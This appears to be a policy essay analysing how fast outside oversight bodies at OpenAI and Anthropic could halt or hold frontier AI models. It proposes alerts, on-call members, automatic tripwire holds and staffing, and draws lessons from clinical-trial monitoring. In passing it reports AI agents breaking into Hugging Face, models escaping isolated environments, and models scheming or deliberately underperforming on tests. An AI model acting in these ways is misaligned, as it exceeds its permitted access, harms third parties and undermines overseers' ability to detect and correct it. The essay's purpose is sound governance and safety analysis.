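Suppose managers tell the committee about a model 14 days before they want to release it. If members call a special session, they need three days to convene, seven to review the evidence and one to decide, which leaves three days to spare. A monthly committee that waits for its next meeting takes 23 days on average to decide. If the release needs the committee's approval, it is delayed by nine days. If the release goes ahead unless the committee objects, customers have the model for nine days before the committee decides. For a quarterly committee, the nine days become 40.

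An objecting body needs eight days for review and decision, so it could act in time only if its next scheduled meeting fell within six days of the notice. That would happen about one time in five for a body that meets monthly and one time in fifteen for one that meets quarterly.

The default also affects how managers behave beforehand. Under an approval rule, they lose money each day the members wait for documents, so they have a reason to brief the committee early, answer questions quickly and perhaps pay for staff. Under an objection rule, a badly informed committee doesn't delay the release. Most managers wouldn't hide evidence, but they would have little reason to hurry, and the final weeks before a launch are busy.

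An approval rule also has drawbacks. Members who know they are holding up a product may approve it before they finish reading. They could also delay a safe model for weeks because one of them is travelling, which might keep a useful tool or a security fix from the people who need it. These problems are good reasons to give an approving body enough staff and a deadline, but weak reasons to switch to an objection rule, under which the same understaffed members would be just as slow and the public would bear the risk of their delay.

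On paper, OpenAI's committee has a right of approval, so a slow response should delay a release. But if employees follow the order of decisions in the Preparedness Framework, the committee would have to object to stop a release, regardless of the contract with the Foundation.

The default works against the Trust at almost every step. A launch at Anthropic goes ahead unless the board stops it, and the board's membership stays the same unless the trustees change it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" whose effects would reach far beyond Anthropic. A capability jump is surely one of those, but choosing directors is a way to prepare for such a moment. If the trustees picked the wrong people, they would probably find out too late to replace them.

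### What if there is no launch to hold?

A capability jump may first appear in a model that the company has no immediate plans to sell. Engineers can start using it for their own work within days, and they can keep using it until somebody stops them. Even if the committee's approval right covers internal deployment, which is plausible but uncertain, the committee would in practice have to object to a model already in use, and engineers would keep using it during the committee's 21 days.

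The rules are also weaker for internal use, which the Frontier Governance Framework mostly leaves out. OpenAI had no published safeguards for critical models, so it improvised its protections for Astra "at the moment of need", as Not For Private Gain puts it. This weakens oversight and also slows it, because members with no agreed standard must work out what would be good enough before they can ask whether the company has done it.

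Christiano worries most about a version of this problem in which AI systems do all of the work of AI research, which he expects may soon be possible. Better training methods would then improve these automated researchers and let the company run more of them, and they would find still better methods. He cites OpenAI's prediction that it might have such systems within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

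People disagree about whether this loop would speed up or slow down. It could slow down because ideas get harder to find and because experiments need computing power, which automated researchers can't create just by thinking. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both limits. If it is, he believes the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

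Nine years of progress in six months is 18 times the past average rate. The table applies this faster rate to the response times in the worked example.

| Response | Days | Past algorithmic progress that would fit into the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, special session | 21 | About 1 year |
| Trust, replacing a director | 54 | About 2.7 years |
| Committee, quarterly meeting | 64 | About 3.2 years |

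These figures assume steady progress over the six months. In a feedback loop, progress would start more slowly and then accelerate, giving outside members more time at the beginning and less later. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 60 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The fifth doubling would take about 25 days and the sixth about 20. A quarterly committee would be too slow from the start, and after roughly 200 days even the committee's special session would take longer than a doubling.

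There is good reason to doubt the forecast's dates, even if this arithmetic is right. Full automation is a demanding condition, and a company would probably first go through a long period in which AI systems did much of the research and people did the rest. Outside members could use that period to prepare, but only if someone told them what share of the work the company's models were doing. A release review alone might not show them, because the most capable research system could be one that customers never see.

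Holding back a release might even make this situation harder to oversee, because customers, regulators and outside researchers learn what a model can do partly by using it. If the committee halted a launch while engineers kept using the model to build its successor, the feedback loop would continue and the public would know less about the company's abilities. A halt would still protect people from misuse by customers, which may be reason enough to order one, but it wouldn't slow the research that worries Christiano.

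Anthropic faces the same question more openly. In Thezvi's reading, its registration statement presents recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the Trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trustees' right to advance notice probably wouldn't apply when Anthropic used a new model in its own research. They would have to learn about it from a briefing, a board meeting or METR's staff inside the company, and then begin the 54-day route.

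Employees can act much faster, as OpenAI's staff did in September. No committee of part-time members could act that fast, and asking them to would be unreasonable. The July attack lasted a weekend, so even a special session called on the first morning would probably have met after most of the damage was done.

The committee has a better opportunity to act once managers have stopped a run, because the company then loses money while the members review the case, as it would under an approval rule. The 11 days the example allows for a special session, review and decision would have fitted into OpenAI's two-week pause in August. It isn't publicly known whether the company sought the committee's agreement before restarting its largest training run. If it did, the members had enough time for one of the most important decisions of the year.

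Embedded assessors could improve detection and notice at this stage. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and Apollo's second report will cover internal deployment. But an assessment that ends with a report, like a scheduled meeting, can miss a jump that comes just after data collection ends. The assessors would help more if they could warn Kolter or Christiano on the day they saw something alarming. The published terms of Transluce's pilot don't describe an emergency line to the committee.

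## Which changes would let an outside body act faster?

The biggest improvement would be to stop work first and let outside members decide when it restarts. At present, they have to hear about a problem, meet, study the evidence and vote before anything stops. Those steps take 13 of the 21 days in the example for OpenAI's committee. The table shows how much each of four proposals would shorten the example on its own. It assumes that permanent staff would cut the review from seven days to three, and that a member on call would need one day to read a summary and decide.

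| Change | Delay it shortens | Days until work stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21 |
| Alerts sent directly to members | Notice | 19 |
| Permanent technical staff | Review | 17 |
| One member on call | Convening, review and decision | 11 |
| Automatic hold at a threshold | Everything between detection and enforcement | 8 |

A fifth proposal would extend approval rights to training and internal deployment. It wouldn't shorten any step, but nobody could use the model while the members deliberated. All five proposals depend on staff noticing the problem, which takes seven of the eight days in the last row.

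### Alerts that don't wait for managers

The easiest change is to send the most serious alerts to a committee member at the same time as OpenAI's security team. This saves only two days in the example, but the example assumes that managers report promptly. In 2026, OpenAI's responders knew about suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and thought the evaluation could continue. A useful rule would therefore require a message whenever a specific event occurs, such as a model getting out of its isolated environment, regardless of how serious anyone thinks it is.

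According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI has a process for giving embedded assessors formal statements about things they have learned informally. That helps them publish, but they should also be able to call Kolter the same day they see something alarming.

Employees may know more than either group. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a board set up to reduce the risks of a developer's models, whether outside or internal, could be a contact point for whistleblowers. They think this would work only if employees trusted the board and at least one member had relevant experience, and they warn that a badly run channel could make things worse. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to the committee after losing their jobs. A confidential line would let employees write while they still had access to the evidence.

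More alerts would also mean more unreliable information. Schuett and his co-authors expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports sometimes too negative, so they advise boards to check several sources against each other. AI can't yet do all of that checking, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found their own AI agents unreliable. An outside director would also struggle to check raw alerts alone.

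### One member on call

Formal rules about meetings can make a board too slow for an emergency. Schuett and his co-authors point out that a high quorum (the number of members who must take part) or a requirement for a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. A board that can hold special meetings only at the company's request may be unable to respond at all. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts, normally requires eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and two days' notice for a remote one, though it can waive the two-day notice in an imminent emergency.

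A member on call could order a hold without a meeting. To limit the damage from a mistake, the hold could end after 14 days unless the full committee confirmed it, and the same member couldn't renew it alone. In the example, the committee needs 11 days to convene, review the evidence and decide, so 14 days would be enough.

OpenAI's committee may not need anyone else's permission to let one member act on its behalf. Delaware law generally lets a board committee delegate its powers to a subcommittee of one member, unless the board's resolution or the organisation's rules forbid it. The committee's unpublished written consent might forbid it. Kolter and Christiano would be the natural choices because they understand the technology and have no vote at OpenAI Group, but two people with other jobs would find it hard to cover every week of the year.

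Anthropic's trustees would gain more from such a power, since they have no direct way to delay a launch. They would also need a longer hold, because in the earlier example, persuading the directors to vote for a delay takes 17 days after the trustees hear of the problem, and replacing a director takes 42. Anthropic would have to grant the Trust this right. Alternatively, its board could let either member of the safety and risk committee order a hold. The Trust chose both members, so this would give the trustees some indirect influence over emergencies without changing the trust agreement.

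### Holds that start automatically

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, recommended "tripwires" for internal use of advanced models. A tripwire is a test result or other condition that obliges the company to act. Engineers can work as normal until a model meets it. The company commits to its response in advance, so managers don't have to decide under pressure whether a result is bad enough to justify stopping.

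OpenAI has moved some way towards this. On September 28, 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job involving AI agents must have an approved safety case. The committee could use both the approvals and Control Room. If a job lost its approval when a model crossed a threshold, and only the committee could restore it, the hold would start within a minute of the result.

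OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the same time the committee needs in the example. As far as is publicly known, management decided when the pause began and ended. Under an automatic rule, a similar pause would have ended only when the members agreed.

A threshold could also depend on how much models have improved since the members' last review. For example, a hold could start whenever a chosen measure of ability had doubled. If ability doubled every 120 days, the members would review models about three times a year. If the doubling time fell to 30 days, they would review them every month, without anyone having to notice the change and call a meeting.

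Like monitoring systems, thresholds can miss a new kind of ability. A model might also perform badly in a test on purpose. Apollo therefore wants companies to test a model for scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) before they use it internally. These tests are immature, so an automatic hold should supplement a member's power to order one.

### Staff of their own

Permanent staff would save time mainly because they would have read most of the evidence before an emergency. They could attend the company's safety meetings, follow test results weekly and tell the body's members what was new. Schuett and his co-authors describe a similar role in which a board member, called a liaison, joins particular teams or meetings to learn how the company works.

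Other boards have had this kind of help. The Policing Project at New York University's law school did research and drafted reports for Axon's ethics board. Meta's Oversight Board has an annual budget of $20 million. That is about 0.01% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, so the Foundation could afford a similar budget.

Where a board's money and staff come from also matters, because a company that pays a board directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta funds its board through a trust, several years in advance. Under OpenAI's support agreement, by contrast, OpenAI Group provides the Foundation with personnel. Analysts who expect to return to a job at the company might hesitate to recommend a halt, so the Foundation should hire its own. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish figures for the money, staff and technical access it gives the committee, so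 that the public can track them from year to year.

### Consent before training and internal use

Apollo proposes that an internal team test each new model and report to an independent board, which would decide whether the company's employees could use it. If the board approved a model, it would write a policy on who could use it and for what. Apollo suggests that government officials could eventually make up this board if models became a concern for national security.

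Companies and laboratories in other industries face rules well before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the health department before it can possess the Ebola virus, even for research. A company that wants to test a new pesticide generally needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency. Before a company test-markets a new chemical, it must tell the agency the maximum quantity it will make and how many people it might expose. Apollo treats these rules as a precedent for limits on internal use of AI.

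Consenting to a model's release can't replace consenting to its internal use, because the two versions may differ. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. The committee could therefore approve a version that refuses dangerous requests while engineers use one that doesn't. Internal models may also have deeper access to the company's systems, or direct other AI systems with little human supervision.

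The members couldn't approve every experiment, so their right to consent would have to cover only major steps. OpenAI had four main launches in 2026 up to Astra. If each of those models had needed consent before its largest training run, before internal use and before release, the committee would have made 12 decisions in about eight months, which is 132 days of work at 11 days each. Some reviews could overlap, but five part-time members with no staff would probably start approving models without reading much about them.

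### How clinical trials do it

Medicine has for decades used outsiders to review risky projects while they are under way. A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who examine the results of a clinical trial as they accumulate. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, sets up the committee. The committee's main job is to recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

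In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the treatment and who is getting a placebo. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the data monitoring committee is often the only group that can see the results separated by treatment while the trial is running. If more patients are dying on the drug than on the placebo, the committee may know before the company sponsoring the trial does.

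American rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024), but many sponsors use one anyway. Guidance on these committees from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, dates from 2006. The agency drafted a replacement because sponsors now use the committees more often and in new ways, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). The replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations aren't binding.

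A clinical trial committee normally works under a charter that the sponsor and members agree on before they look at any results. The charter sets out how often the members meet, how they make decisions, what their reports contain and who can see the reports. A statistician from outside the trial team usually prepares the reports. The schedule depends on how quickly patients join and how dangerous the treatment might be, so a committee might meet after every 100 patients as well as every six months. The chair can also call an unscheduled meeting if an unexpected injury needs review sooner.

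Charters often include stopping rules, which say how strong the evidence must be before the members recommend ending a trial early. The rules need to be strict because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If researchers test a useless drug once at the common 5% standard, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they check the accumulating data five times and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. One common rule therefore accepts an early benefit only if chance would produce the result less than one time in a thousand. Members can usually recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence, and they treat the rules as guidelines because no formula anticipates every injury.

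### The AstraZeneca pause

In September 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford were testing a coronavirus vaccine when a volunteer in Britain became ill. The university's standard review process triggered a pause in vaccination at all its trial sites worldwide on September 6 (University of Oxford, 2020). About 18,000 people had received study vaccines by then. Their follow-up appointments continued, so the researchers kept collecting safety data during the pause.

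*Here's what pausing the AstraZeneca-Oxford coronavirus vaccine trial really means* (Saey, Lambert and Cunningham) dates the pause to September 8, probably because it became public then. On September 9, AstraZeneca called it "a routine action" that follows any potentially unexplained illness in a trial. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the independent committee would guide the company on when to restart the trial (The BMJ).

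The British trial resumed on September 12, six days after the pause began. The independent safety committee and the British regulator had both recommended it, according to PBS's *Oxford and AstraZeneca resume coronavirus vaccine trial* (2020). KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Vaccine Trial Resumes In UK After Weeklong Pause* reported that the company was still working with health authorities on whether the American trial could restart. That trial did not resume until October 23, 47 days after the pause began, according to *What you need to know about the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial pause*.

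The British committee could act in under a week partly because the review process had already halted vaccinations. Nobody had to persuade the company to stop, and the members only had to decide whether restarting was safe. The trial team also didn't need to prove that the vaccine had caused the illness before pausing. In the OpenAI example, by contrast, staff spend a week running tests and ruling out a mistake before anyone tells the committee. If the hold began with the first worrying result, they could do much of that checking while the hold was in place.

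The most important flaw in the comparison is that a data monitoring committee may know more about a trial's results than the sponsor does, whereas OpenAI's committee knows mostly what managers and employees tell it. AI oversight can't easily copy the blinded trial, because a company can't hide a model's abilities from the engineers who are building it. The nearest equivalent would be for outside assessors to run tests and send the results to the committee and the company at the same time.

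Clinical trials also produce clearer evidence than AI tests. Doctors can diagnose a patient's illness and compare it with what happened in the placebo group. When an AI model behaves oddly in one test, there is no placebo group to compare it with, and researchers may disagree about whether the behaviour was dangerous.

Finally, a data monitoring committee only gives advice, but a regulator can order the trial to stop. Sponsors also need the regulator's approval to sell the drug, and could be refused it if they ignore the committee. OpenAI's committee has more formal power than a data monitoring committee, but much less outside enforcement to back it up. If OpenAI ignored its committee, it might face a lawsuit from the Foundation or the attorneys general, but it wouldn't need a licence for its next model.

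### The case against an outside veto

Many objections to an outside veto apply at any speed, but acting fast makes some of them worse. The most common is that part-time outsiders don't know enough to judge a frontier model. Schuett and his co-authors accept much of this. They think complex, high-stakes cases need members who give the board a lot of time, but qualified people are scarce and usually have other jobs. Staff and outside assessors would help, though they come from the same small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies. A short hold also requires less knowledge than a final verdict, because a member on call only has to recognise that an important safety question has no good answer yet, which a careful outsider can often do.

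A stronger objection is that if OpenAI holds a release and a competitor with weaker safeguards doesn't, the leading model could be a more dangerous one. This is a serious problem for a long pause in training, but less so for a two-week hold on a release, since OpenAI's main launches in 2026 were seven to eleven weeks apart and its engineers could keep working on the next model. AstraZeneca was also in a race, with people dying in a pandemic, and it still paused its vaccine trial over one illness.

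OpenAI's Charter, which the restructuring agreements require the company to follow, promises that if another project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This doesn't answer the objection, because the promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. Common rules would help more. If the developers that signed the White House Accord gave their board committees the same power to order a hold, each would have less reason to fear that the others would overtake it during a pause. Developers that hadn't signed could still overtake them.

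False alarms are likely if companies test models often. A test that wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time has about a 41% chance of doing so at least once if staff run it every week for a year. Ten such tests would produce about five false alarms a year. Staff could reduce false alarms by repeating a failed test before starting a long hold, although repetition won't help if the test is faulty.

Whether five false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do. Suppose a hold does one unit of harm to the company and would prevent 50 units of harm if the alarm were real. Holds are then worthwhile, on average, if at least one alarm in 50 is real. This calculation leaves out how people react to false alarms. Engineers who lose a week's work to a faulty test may look for ways around the next one, and members who receive constant alarms may stop reading them. Brief holds that stop only the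 affected job would do less of this damage than stopping the whole company.

Members can also lose their independence or their seats. Apollo notes that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cites the 2023 crisis at OpenAI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) treats the same crisis as showing the limits of relying on a nonprofit structure. The risk remains at OpenAI, because a Foundation board made up mostly of the company's directors decides who sits on the committee.

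Schuett and his co-authors would let a company remove board members only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because of how they decided a case. They also think a board is more independent if it picks its own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do. But members who are hard to remove could abuse their power, and Schuett's team acknowledges that a powerful board needs oversight of its own. OpenAI could make a modest improvement by notifying the attorneys general before it removes a committee member, and giving the reason. The existing rule requires notice of changes to the committee's authority, but a change in its members could matter just as much.

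The last objection is that a veto could make a company less careful. Schuett and his co-authors warn that if other teams rely on a board to catch problems, they may assess risks less thoroughly. This would be particularly bad if the board had time for only a brief check of their work. Managers might also tell the public that independent experts had approved a model after those experts had spent only an afternoon reviewing it.

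A company can guard against this by requiring its chief executive and head of safety to sign a statement, before the committee sees a model, that they consider it safe to release, with their reasons. The committee could still refuse, but its consent wouldn't relieve the executives of responsibility. Similarly, in clinical trials, the sponsor remains responsible for patients' safety whatever its monitoring committee recommends.

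Keeping the public from being falsely reassured is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated 12 developers on their published policies and gave OpenAI 90% for board-level oversight, tied for the highest score, partly because its board can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic got 25%, and nine of the 12 got 10% or less. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rating probably described the policy fairly, but it couldn't measure whether directors would hear about a problem in time to use their powers. For outsiders to judge that, OpenAI would have to publish how often the committee had ordered a hold and how many days it took for the first warning to reach its members.
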